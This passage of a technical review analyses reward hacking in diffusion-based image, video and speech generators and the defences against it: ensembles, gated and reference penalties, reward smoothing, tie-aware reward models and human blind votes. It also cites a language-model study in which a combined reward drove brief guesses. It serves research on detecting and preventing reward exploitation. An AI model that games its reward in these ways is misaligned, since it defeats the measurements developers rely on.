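| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of that run's loss in HPSv3. Its HPSv3 score was still below the untrained generator's, while the uniform penalty raised HPSv3 above that level. However, the uniformly penalised run had improved much less at composition, so this comparison is at equal training time, not equal reward. In Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments, a uniformly penalised generator also reached 0.95 on GenEval after longer training. On this evidence, GARDO clearly saves training time but may not lead to a better final generator.

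Results are stronger with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't need the probabilities of individual steps. After 400 steps, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3. A uniform penalty scored lower on both, with 0.72 and 11.51 after 400 steps and 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200. However, diversity fell in all of these runs, to 14.57 with GARDO.

GARDO also generalised better on a counting task. He and colleagues trained generators on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The untrained generator succeeded 1% of the time. A uniform penalty with β = 0.04 raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. These results support the complaint that a penalty on every image can prevent a generator from learning to do things its reference model can't.

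Some of GARDO's held-out scores are not independent of its training. He et al. list Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but the gate uses both to decide which images to penalise. They measure diversity with DINOv3, which also supplies the features for the diversity term. Of the scores in the table, only HPSv3 and PickScore were not used in GARDO's training, and on the GenEval task both ended slightly below the untrained generator's scores. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 28.2 to 29.4. The HPSv3 result with DiffusionNFT doesn't have this overlap with training.

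The choice of auxiliary models also limits what the gate can detect. In Hong and colleagues' test, both auxiliary models often scored the flawed image higher, and Aesthetic Score did so more often than not. The gate gives the two models equal weight. It probably works well for the blurred backgrounds and noise that He and colleagues show in their unpenalised runs, but a sharp, colourful picture with an extra arm could easily pass. A model like ArtifactReward might be a better third member, although no one appears to have tried this.

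The main results show the effect of removing the diversity term but don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the moving reference, so they don't show whether the gate works much better than penalising a random 10% of images. He and colleagues also compared GARDO with training on a weighted sum of all three scores, in which the text check had a weight of 0.8 and each auxiliary model 0.1. The sum improved text rendering much more slowly. This is some evidence for using the auxiliary models as a check instead of a goal, but it comes from a single set of weights.

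### A target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues keep several scores in the reward but change how the generator pursues them. They note that the highest score a good picture can get differs from prompt to prompt, while the usual training objective ignores this. It minimises

$$C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. Ba and colleagues blame this shared target for some reward hacking. But $C$ disappears when one takes the gradient, so its value can't affect training. The more convincing part of their argument is that the objective has no stopping point. Once a picture is as good as the prompt allows, only the reward models' errors can raise its score further.

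The untrained model first generates 50 images per prompt, and those on the Pareto frontier serve as targets that give training a stopping point. An image is on the frontier if no other image is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. With two scores, for example, images at (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) are all on the frontier, but one at (1, 1) is not. Training then moves the scores of weaker images toward the targets using optimal transport, which matches the two sets of scores so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. Since the untrained model has already reached these targets, moving toward them shouldn't require the extreme scores typical of hacked images.

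Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images for signs of collapse. If it finds any, it drops the reward model that seems responsible, and training resumes from an earlier checkpoint. In a test on 200 samples, it agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. Training began with four reward models: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. GPT-4o dropped HPS first, at step 200. Once only reliable models remain, the targets are taken from the best images in the current batch, so the targets can rise during training.

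Ba and colleagues judged each model's reliability by how often it predicts human choices. CLIP did so 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP 88% each. ICT and HP come from the group's own earlier work, as does one of the two datasets behind these figures, so their lead may be smaller on independent data.

They measured success by joint domination, the share of images that beat the untrained generator's on every score in a set.

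| Training | ICT and HP | All four scores |
|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% |
| Equal weights on all four | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Best of four weighted sums | 29.5% | 13.4% |
| Pareto-guided training | 48.0% | 17.1% |

The best weighted sum differs between the two columns. If two generators were equally good, one would beat the other by chance on both of two unrelated scores 25% of the time, and on all of four unrelated scores 6% of the time. The weighted sums barely exceeded 25% on ICT and HP, and training on HP alone did better than any of them. Adding weaker reward models to a good one apparently made the result worse.

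These scores were also training rewards, but PickScore, which was held out of training, shows the same pattern. It was 22.74 for the untrained generator, between 22.68 and 22.70 for the weighted sums, and 22.82 for Pareto-guided training. Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the images from Pareto-guided training to those from a weighted sum 80% of the time, to those from the untrained generator 76% of the time, and to those from HP alone 61% of the time.

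Dropping weak models accounts for a large part of the improvement. With fixed targets and no inspection by GPT-4o, 7.4% of images dominated on all four scores. Adding inspection raised this to 14.9%, and moving targets raised it further to 17.1%. In the text experiments, by contrast, the ensembles kept all their members throughout, and the combining rule had to limit the damage from a bad member.

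### Repairing a single reward model

Extra reward models take time to run, and good ones may not exist for the quality being rewarded. Two groups have instead tried to make a single reward model harder to exploit.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace an image's score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of the image. If the alterations have a size of at most $\rho$, a first-order approximation gives

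$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \;\approx\; r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|.$$

This resembles a conservative ensemble in which nearby images replace the extra members and steepness replaces disagreement. Scores that depend on the exact pattern of pixels fall much more than scores that change gradually. Kim and Sim's method, RSA-FT, does the same with small changes to the generator's weights. It needs the reward model's gradient, so they tested it only with methods that use reward backpropagation.

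They first checked whether steepness predicts hacking. While Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPS, steepness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But steepness and the scores all change during training, so these correlations don't show that steepness causes the scores to decline.

The training results are more persuasive. The table shows scores on DrawBench with DRaFT-LV, a version of Clark and colleagues' backpropagation method.

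| Training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |

Smoothing raised both the training reward and the held-out scores, so it did more than slow the optimisation. It also helped when the reward was already a sum of HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score, raising the held-out ImageReward score from 1.19 to 1.27 with the DRTune method. Seventeen people compared images from the different versions, but Kim and Sim consider the sample too small for firm conclusions.

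Smoothing can't correct a broad bias. At Kim and Sim's setting of $\rho = 0.01$, an alteration spread evenly over a 512 × 512 colour image changes each value by only about 0.00001, so the altered versions are nearly identical. If a reward model overrates oversaturated pictures in general, it will overrate all of these versions, and their minimum score will also be too high.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, target exactly this type of bias. HPS turns the image and the prompt into vectors and scores the match by the angle between them. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPS overrates glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy picture's score. Their method, D²-Align, learns a vector $b$ that has a similar effect on any prompt. With $e$ as the prompt's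 vector, it replaces $e$ with

$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \frac{e \pm b}{\|e \pm b\|}, \qquad \omega > 1.$$

For small $b$, this is roughly $e + (2\omega - 1)\,b$. The correction therefore raises or lowers an image's score by nearly the same amount whatever the prompt, so it can offset a general bias toward glossy images but not a bias that appears only with certain subjects.

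D²-Align first learns the vector $b$ by maximising the corrected score of the untrained generator's images. It then fixes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward. The vector points toward whatever features HPS associates with the untrained generator's output, so images that lack those features score lower, but the first stage does not identify gloss as an error. The correction acts as a mild reference penalty inside the reward model, and it relies on the untrained generator being free of the bias.

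Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity than with Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO, a related method that combines HPS and CLIP, and they report similar results from human evaluations. They measured diversity with a benchmark they built of 3,200 prompts that ask for specific identities, styles, layouts and tones. This tests whether a generator can still produce different things on request. A generator could pass and still draw nearly the same picture every time it gets the same prompt, which is the collapse Liu and colleagues saw with PickScore.

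They also criticise reference penalties and ensembles for changing only the size of the reward and not the direction it pushes the generator. This is too strong for ensembles, because the gradient of a sum of two different scores usually points in a different direction from either one. That is how HPS could restore detail that a composition check had removed. Their other objection, that results depend heavily on the weights, is easier to support. Ba and colleagues tried four sets of weights on the same four rewards, and none matched HP alone on joint domination.

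## Video generators judged by human voters

Held-out metrics can miss the same faults as the training reward, a weakness that blind human votes avoid. A voter watches two videos made for the same prompt, without knowing which generator made which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Voters can object to anything they see, including faults that no metric measures, and a generator can't learn to exploit votes cast after training.

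Human votes can also miss faults. If a fault ruins 1% of a generator's videos, there is about a 60% chance that 50 comparisons will include no example of it, and 400 comparisons will include only about four. Votes on single pairs can't reveal a loss of variety, such as the same lighting in every scene.

People also disagree when they judge videos. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators judge videos and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.35 when the annotators compared two videos and 0.49 when they passed or failed each video separately.

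### Ten thousand votes

Ye and colleagues collected human votes to test DDRL (data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning), a method that replaces the usual reference penalty with the generator's original training loss. They started from the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, an NVIDIA model designed to make physically plausible videos.

They trained each version on two rewards, VideoAlign and VBench. VideoAlign is a fine-tuned vision-language model that scores visual quality, motion quality and the match with the prompt, and the reward was the average of these three scores. The VBench reward averaged five automatic metrics: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality.

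Ye and colleagues compared DDRL with Flow-GRPO, which uses a reverse KL penalty, and with DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty but starts all videos for a prompt from the same noise. The experiments took about a million GPU hours, more than 15% of which went into finding good settings for the two rival methods. Fifteen people then made about 9,600 comparisons on 1,044 test prompts. Each comparison was between a DDRL video and one from a rival method or the untrained generator.

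The table gives each method's average reward and, in brackets, its vote margin, which is the percentage of comparisons it won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

| Generator, reward and task | Untrained | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign, text to video | 0.408 (−22.9) | 0.715 (−10.5) | 0.408 (−6.7) | 0.604 |
| 2B, VideoAlign, image to video | 0.079 (−4.2) | 0.254 (−6.4) | 0.069 (−13.0) | 0.177 |
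| 2B, VBench, text to video | 0.830 (−8.9) | 0.849 (−6.9) | 0.830 (−4.2) | 0.842 |
| 2B, VBench, image to video | 0.810 (−15.7) | 0.822 (−8.0) | 0.807 (−9.6) | 0.819 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, text to video | 0.359 (−8.4) | 0.494 (−4.9) | 0.476 (−6.7) | 0.555 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, image to video | 0.058 (−12.5) | 0.160 (−5.9) | 0.128 (−11.6) | 0.134 |
| 14B, VBench, text to video | 0.820 (−4.5) | 0.834 (−3.1) | 0.829 (−7.3) | 0.835 |
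| 14B, VBench, image to video | 0.813 (−4.5) | 0.818 (−4.2) | 0.808 (−5.4) | 0.819 |

Voters preferred DDRL in every comparison. DanceGRPO had the higher reward in five of the eight settings, so someone choosing by reward in those settings would have picked the generator voters liked less.

The component scores of the VideoAlign reward suggest why. On text to video with the smaller generator, DanceGRPO raised motion quality from −0.45 to 0.16 and visual quality from −0.01 to 0.49, but the match with the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50, a loss not visible in the average. DDRL improved all three scores, though it raised motion and visual quality less than DanceGRPO did. Improving all three scores does not guarantee winning votes, however. With the 14-billion-parameter generator, Flow-GRPO also did so and still lost to DDRL by 6.7 and 11.6 points.

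If the votes were spread evenly, each margin is based on about 400 comparisons. With half of them ties, the sampling error is about ±7 points. Fewer than half of the 24 margins exceed that, but all 24 favour DDRL, which would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good.

The margins by which the other methods trailed DDRL are a poor guide to how those methods rank against each other. On text to video with VideoAlign, Flow-GRPO left the smaller generator's reward unchanged and barely moved its three component scores. Yet voters put the Flow-GRPO version 6.7 points behind DDRL and the untrained generator 22.9 points behind. On image to video, the untrained generator trailed by less than the Flow-GRPO version. Either the voters noticed changes that VideoAlign doesn't measure, or the votes are noisier than the sampling error suggests.

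### Two votes on DanceGRPO

In a separate vote, Ye and colleagues compared trained generators directly with the untrained one, after 256 iterations of training on VideoAlign.

| Training | Trained preferred | Tie | Untrained preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 6% | 62% | 32% |
| Flow-GRPO, β = 0.001 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Flow-GRPO, β = 0.01 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| DDRL, β = 0.01 | 32% | 52% | 16% |

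Here voters clearly preferred the untrained generator's videos to DanceGRPO's. The main table, however, would suggest that DanceGRPO improved the videos. DanceGRPO trails DDRL by 6.2 points on average, compared with 10.2 for the untrained generator, and its gap is smaller in seven of eight settings.

Voters judged different generators in the two votes. Ye and colleagues stopped all methods at 128 iterations for the main comparison because they had seen the damage at 256. They also made the test videos with a moving average of the weights from the whole run, which lags behind the latest weights and so stays closer to the generator they started from. For the 14-billion-parameter version, they lowered the learning rate too.

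The simplest explanation is that DanceGRPO's videos improved at first and then got worse, like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' text experiments. The evidence for the improvement is only indirect, because voters did not compare the 128-iteration generator directly with the untrained one. Both lost to the same opponent, and the 128-iteration generator lost by less.

Ye and colleagues write that only DDRL raises rewards in a way that voters prefer. The 256-iteration vote fits this claim better than the main table does, because in the main table early stopping and weight averaging seem to have prevented most of DanceGRPO's damage without a KL penalty.

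The 256-iteration vote may also have been small. All its percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 comparisons per method. If there were 50, DDRL beat the untrained generator 16 to 8, with 26 ties, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. A gap as large as DanceGRPO's 3–16 loss would arise by chance much less often.

### A stable divergence and noisy videos

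A Flow-GRPO run with β = 0.1, ten times the value in the main comparison, gave the least favourable result for the reference penalty. The KL divergence from the reference model levelled off around the middle of training, but videos from later in the run contained unrealistic noise textures. The evidence is a curve and sample videos, with no count of how often the textures appeared.

Ye and colleagues blame how reverse KL is measured. The penalty uses the trained generator's own noisy videos, which reward training makes increasingly unlike the reference model's training data. Staying close to the reference model's predictions then no longer keeps the video realistic. For example, if the generator and the reference model both predict that a strange texture should stay, the penalty for that denoising step is zero.

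This can happen without contradicting the DPOK bound, under which a small total divergence keeps the finished videos close to the reference model's. If the total divergence was small, the reference model must sometimes produce such textures itself.

A stable divergence can also be large. If a compressed video consists of five million numbers, and the trained generator shifts each by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation in one denoising step, the divergence for that step is already 250 nats.

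The usual shortcut of treating the current noisy video as fixed when computing the penalty's gradient may also matter. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes this shortcut, much as Fan and colleagues did for images. The penalty then pulls the generator's predictions towards the reference model's on the noisy videos that the generator reaches, but doesn't discourage it from reaching strange ones. That could produce the same failure even with a good reference model.

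### Using the training loss as a penalty

DDRL measures the divergence on noised versions of existing videos instead. Take a real video, add noise step by step, and ask how probable it is that the generator would retrace those steps in reverse. Averaged over real videos, this gives a forward KL divergence. Each step is again a comparison of two Gaussians with the same spread, so the divergence reduces to

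$$\text{constant} + \sum_{t} w_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that was actually added and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it. Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary diffusion loss. DDRL therefore continues the original training alongside the reward training, and it doesn't need to keep a reference network in memory. If the original data are unavailable, developers can generate videos or images with the untrained model in advance and use those.

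Simply swapping reverse KL for forward KL would change the optimum. If the objective is the average reward minus β times the forward KL, the best generator is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\mu - r(x)},$$

with the constant $\mu$ set above the highest reward so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example of a flawed image that the proxy reward overrates by 5 points, the image's share at β = 1 rises to 80%, compared with 13% under reverse KL.

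The forward KL penalty is so small here because it averages over the reference model's samples, which hardly ever include the flawed image. If half of a model's output is something new, the penalty is about 0.7 nats, however strange the new output is. The reverse KL penalty grows without limit as that output becomes rarer in the reference model. Forward KL heavily penalises dropping things that the reference model or the data contain.

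DDRL's theorem restores the usual optimum by transforming the reward. With $p_{\text{data}}$ as the distribution of the data and $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[Z e^{-r(x)/\beta}\big] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Raising the probability of $x$ slightly changes this objective at the rate $-Ze^{-r(x)/\beta} + p_{\text{data}}(x)/\pi(x)$. Setting the rate to zero gives

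$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

which already sums to one. Since the objective is strictly concave, this is the only maximum. It is the reweighting formula from the first section, with the data in place of the reference model. The transformed reward can never exceed zero, so an extremely high score earns little more than a high one.

As He and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the reweighting formula still favours outputs that the proxy overrates. When the data come from the untrained generator, DDRL has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty, and the flawed image gets the same 13%. Real data can do better, because an output that never occurs in the data gets probability zero at any β, but that advantage comes from the data rather than the direction of the KL divergence.

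Ye and colleagues also left the transformation out of the algorithm they ran, to keep reward scales comparable with the other methods. They divided the rewards by their spread within each group and dropped the weights $w_t$ from the diffusion loss. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the generators that people voted on. Their training objective was closer to the lenient one with the untransformed reward.

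One plausible reason it worked so well is that a real network can't add a strange output without affecting others. Each denoising step is a single Gaussian, so moving its centre toward a noise texture moves it away from the real videos that pass through similar noisy states. The diffusion loss then grows with the square of the error.

### Whether the comparison isolates the cause

To show that on-policy measurement of the KL divergence causes the hacking, an experiment would have to change only the penalty. The video experiments changed several things at once:

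| Method | Denoising steps in training | Steps that receive updates | Guidance in training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 20 | 12 | Avoided where possible | None |
| Flow-GRPO | 10 | 10 | Yes | Reverse KL |
| DDRL | 20 | 10 | No | Diffusion loss on real videos |

The test videos used 35 steps with guidance, so Flow-GRPO's blur and grid patterns might partly come from training with fewer steps. Using β = 0.01 for both methods doesn't make their penalties equal, because β multiplies a KL divergence in one method and divides the reward in the other.

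DDRL also trained on real videos, while the competing methods used only the prompts and, for image-to-video, the starting images. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because the generator had already been fine-tuned on the same dataset before reward training, which used at most 8,000 examples from it. A run with the diffusion loss alone, judged by the same voters, would have shown how much the real videos helped.

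An experiment on images comes closer to a fair test. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, computing DDRL's diffusion loss on images the model had generated before this training. They chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy.

| Training | Text accuracy | Vote margin against DDRL | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | – | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 |
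| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | – | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 |

DDRL gave up about two points of text accuracy but kept its held-out scores at their starting level. The other methods tended to produce large, centred captions on simplified pictures. DDRL used no real images here, so real data can't explain its advantage.

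The same table also suggests that the reverse KL penalty helped, though less than the diffusion loss did. The DanceGRPO version in this test was Flow-GRPO without the penalty and with shared starting noise, and it lost to DDRL by more than twice as much as Flow-GRPO did. Ye and colleagues take the held-out scores as a sign that DDRL preserves diversity, but these metrics score one image at a time, so they can't measure diversity.

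The evaluation wasn't independent. NVIDIA presents on-policy regularisation as the reason existing methods are vulnerable to reward hacking, and it used DDRL to train the released Cosmos2.5 models. About half of the 15 voters had co-written the DDRL paper. They didn't know which method had made which video, but people who have watched many over-coloured DanceGRPO videos may recognise the style. Independent voters would make the result much more convincing.

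Ye and colleagues also write that when a generator's diffusion loss rises by more than 10%, its outputs are mostly hacked. They give no error rates for this warning sign, but anyone with suitable data could check it without a second reward model.

### A penalty that keeps faces moving

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, had better results with reverse KL. They wanted a person's face to stay recognisable in videos generated from a photograph. The reward was a face-recognition network's measure of how similar the faces in the generated video were to those in a real video of the same person. A generator can exploit this reward by freezing the face.

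They trained Wan 2.2, an open video generator, by backpropagating the reward through the last four denoising steps, and penalised departure from the original generator at each step. They compared each generated face with the faces from all frames of the real video, to reduce the reward for copying one expression. To measure hacking, they asked the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the face in each video was unnaturally rigid.

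| Weight of the penalty relative to the reward | Face similarity to the photograph | Videos judged hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 0.578 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.754 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.694 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 9% |

A penalty weight of 10 removed most of the hacking and kept about two thirds of the gain in similarity. The lost third may not have been a real improvement, because a frozen face resembles the photograph more than a moving one does. Scoring against all the real frames mattered about as much as the penalty. The hacking rate was 52% without that scoring.

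This result doesn't refute Ye and colleagues' explanation. Training lasted only 100 steps and changed only the part of the generator that handles nearly clean videos, so the noisy videos probably stayed similar to those the reference model was trained on. The result also doesn't show that the penalty works better than early stopping, since an unpenalised run stopped at a similarity of 0.69 might have shown just as little reward hacking.

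In a separate study, 96 volunteers compared videos for 50 photographs. They preferred the trained generator for preserving identity and rated it about equal to the untrained one on visual quality, prompt matching and motion. No one compared videos made with and without the penalty, so the evidence for the penalty comes from Gemini's judgements.

### Flattening the scores of good videos

Lian and colleagues tried to make a single reward model harder to exploit. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training pushes good videos above bad ones but doesn't limit the differences among good videos, so a few with some irrelevant feature can get extreme scores. SoliReward adds pairs in which both videos passed inspection. For these, the loss is

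$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta r),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in score. It is smallest when the two scores are equal.

Adding ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but the generator trained on it did better. Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO and measured human fidelity, an automatic VBench-2.0 score for anatomical correctness and consistent clothing and identity. It was 0.843 before training, 0.869 with the ordinary loss and 0.900 with the added ties. VideoAlign's motion score rose from −0.10 before training to 0.17 with the ordinary loss and 0.33 with the added ties. Neither score was part of the training reward.

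Most of the extra gain in human fidelity came from keeping a person's identity consistent. The anatomy score was 0.915 with the ordinary loss and 0.916 with ties, although deformed bodies were one of the faults the reward model was meant to detect. A second reward-model design also benefited from ties, but no one voted on its videos.

GRPO may undo part of the flattening, because dividing by the spread of scores magnifies small differences within a group. Cai and colleagues address this in LongCat-Video, a 13-billion-parameter generator, by dividing instead by the largest spread of any group in the batch.

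### What developers report

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) left out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference to performance in their tests. Giving each video for a prompt its own starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training, so they started all videos for a prompt from the same noise. They report that training HunyuanVideo with the VideoAlign reward model raised visual quality from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85.

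Those percentages mean little because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary. On the scale that Ye and colleagues used, for example, the untrained generator's motion score was negative. VideoAlign was also the training reward, so the gains show that the optimisation worked but don't show whether the videos improved.

Xue and colleagues have better evidence for combining rewards, but it comes from images. Training the generator FLUX on HPS alone lowered its score on GenEval, the composition check, from 0.659 to 0.561, while training it on both HPS and CLIP raised the score from 0.659 to 0.687. They added the advantages from the two rewards instead of the raw scores, so that neither reward dominated because of its scale.

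LongCat-Video combines four equally weighted rewards with a very small KL penalty (weight 0.0003). Two of the rewards come from the image model HPSv3, one scores motion, and one scores how well the video matches the prompt. Cai and colleagues report that HPSv3 alone pushed the generator toward static videos and that the motion reward counteracted this. They also give the motion model greyscale video so that it can't reward particular colours.

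The LongCat-Video report says that the rewards constrain one another and so act as a natural regulariser. It supports this with example videos and curves of rising training rewards. Human raters compared LongCat-Video with competitors such as Veo 3, but this comparison did not measure how much the combination of rewards contributed.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model both for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers short. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, and when the two rewards were simply added, the model drifted toward brief guesses. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. A still video with attractive frames may be a similarly easy way to score well. If so, the motion reward needs enough weight to stop still videos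 from scoring well.

ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes three reward models, one each for basic quality (prompt matching and stable structure), motion and aesthetics. The developers maximise the combined reward directly and alternate between training the generator and updating the reward models. They state that this works better than DPO, PPO or GRPO and that the repeated rounds raise the achievable quality, but they publish only reward curves, which would also rise during reward hacking. In *RewardDance* (2025), a version of Seedance trained with a larger reward model scored 1.66 on matching videos to text prompts, against 1.63 for Veo 3, but this again compares products rather than testing a defence.

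*ContentV* (2025) dropped the KL penalty because long videos left too little memory for it. The paper also reports that its vision-language reward model rewarded literal adherence to the prompt more than overall video quality.

The number of rewards used to train video generators keeps growing. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) uses eight weighted terms for picture, sound and their synchronisation. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes a method that emphasises visual quality early in training, then coherence over time and prompt matching later. To find out whether such combinations prevent hacking, developers would need to remove one reward at a time and have blind voters compare the results at equal training reward.

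## Speech, 3D shapes and biological sequences

In principle, reward averaging and reference penalties work the same way whether a generator makes pictures, recordings or DNA, but the sources of the rewards differ. Some speech rewards predict human ratings, so training on them is preference-based in the strict sense. Others are computed automatically, for example from how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes the generated speech. Rewards for biological sequences come from laboratory measurements.

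### Penalties for a speech generator

In *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) trained WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that turns text directly into a sound wave. The reward was UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. They compared training with no penalty, with each of two KL penalties, and with their method, DLPO, which subtracts the diffusion loss from the reward. The held-out metrics were NISQA, another predictor of listener ratings, and the word error rate of a speech recogniser. The table gives averages over 200 new texts.

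| Training | UTMOS (reward) | NISQA | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| No penalty | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| KL penalty inside the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3 |
| KL penalty as a separate term (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |
| Diffusion loss alone, no reward | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4 |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2 |
| Real speech | 4.20 | 4.37 | – |

Without a penalty, training damaged the generator. The recordings became noisy and the reward itself fell, so this wasn't reward hacking. The penalties kept the generator stable. In the image experiments, by contrast, generators without a penalty usually reached a high reward but lost quality in other respects.

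DLPO's lead over the KL penalties is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave every penalty a weight of 1 and report no other weights, but the weight multiplies different quantities. The KL divergence starts at zero, while the diffusion loss does not.

It is also unclear why DLPO works. It computes the diffusion loss on the generator's own latest recordings, whereas DDRL, the video method, uses real or previously generated data. Nothing in DLPO's penalty therefore refers to the original generator. A generator that always produced the same recording could learn to predict the added noise perfectly, and its penalty would then be zero.

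Eleven listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings, each with one from DLPO and one from the untrained generator. They preferred DLPO's recording 67% of the time and the untrained generator's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. The DLPO recordings came from an earlier version of the method, and the test included no recordings from the KL-penalised generators.

The automatic scores are weaker evidence. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) searched for small changes to a recording that raised a predictor's score while making at least one independent measure worse. The search succeeded on 90% of recordings with NISQA and 6% with UTMOS. The held-out metric in the DLPO experiments, NISQA, was therefore much easier to hack than the reward, UTMOS.

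NISQA can mislead even though DLPO never optimised it. Alavi and Williamson also trained a noise-removal network on a third predictor without a KL penalty. The reward rose by 0.26, NISQA by 0.34 and UTMOS by 0.02, but distortion worsened by 6 decibels and PESQ, which compares the result with a clean original, fell by 0.23. So several predictors of listener ratings can rise together while the recording moves away from the original, much as held-out image metrics can miss the same flaws as the reward. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so we don't know how bad the results sounded.

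They also retrained the predictor on examples that had fooled it. With the retrained predictor as the reward, PESQ fell by only 0.03, but distortion worsened almost as much as before. Retraining on randomly altered recordings worked about as well.

### Clear but monotonous speech

Many speech developers now use GRPO with automatic rewards. In *F5R-TTS*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a voice-cloning system for accurate transcription by a speech recogniser and for similarity to the target voice, and penalised KL divergence from the frozen pretrained model. On ordinary Mandarin texts, the word error rate fell from 2.01% to 1.48% and voice similarity rose from 0.689 to 0.730. These figures were measured with a different recogniser and voice-matching model from those used for the reward, which makes simple exploitation of the reward less likely. Sun and colleagues report no hacking,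 but they did not run a listening test or a comparison without the penalty. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty.

A listening test can give a very different result from automatic scores. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice with GRPO on two automatic scores, the recogniser's character error rate and the likelihood of the generated speech. They then collected 596 blind votes from 27 people and converted them to chess-style Elo ratings.

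| System | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO, two rewards | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with voice similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human comparisons, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| Human comparisons, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| Human comparisons, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

GRPO produced the clearest speech but received the lowest rating. It scored 396 points below the original voice, which implies that listeners would prefer the original about nine times in ten. Pitch varied less after training, and the speech sounded monotonous.

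Shin and colleagues already combined the scores cautiously, using a weighted harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score. With their weights for three rewards, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.35, whereas an ordinary weighted mean gives 0.74. But a cautious rule can't protect pitch or rhythm when no component measures them, just as combining HPS with an object detector didn't prevent malformed limbs. Adding voice similarity made matters worse, because many recordings then failed to end.

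For the last three rows, the researchers used DPO with 200 new human comparisons per round, updating the reference model each time. This avoided the collapse, but only the second round beat the original voice. Its 40-point lead corresponds to a 56% win rate, and with about 130 votes per system, the lead could be due to chance.

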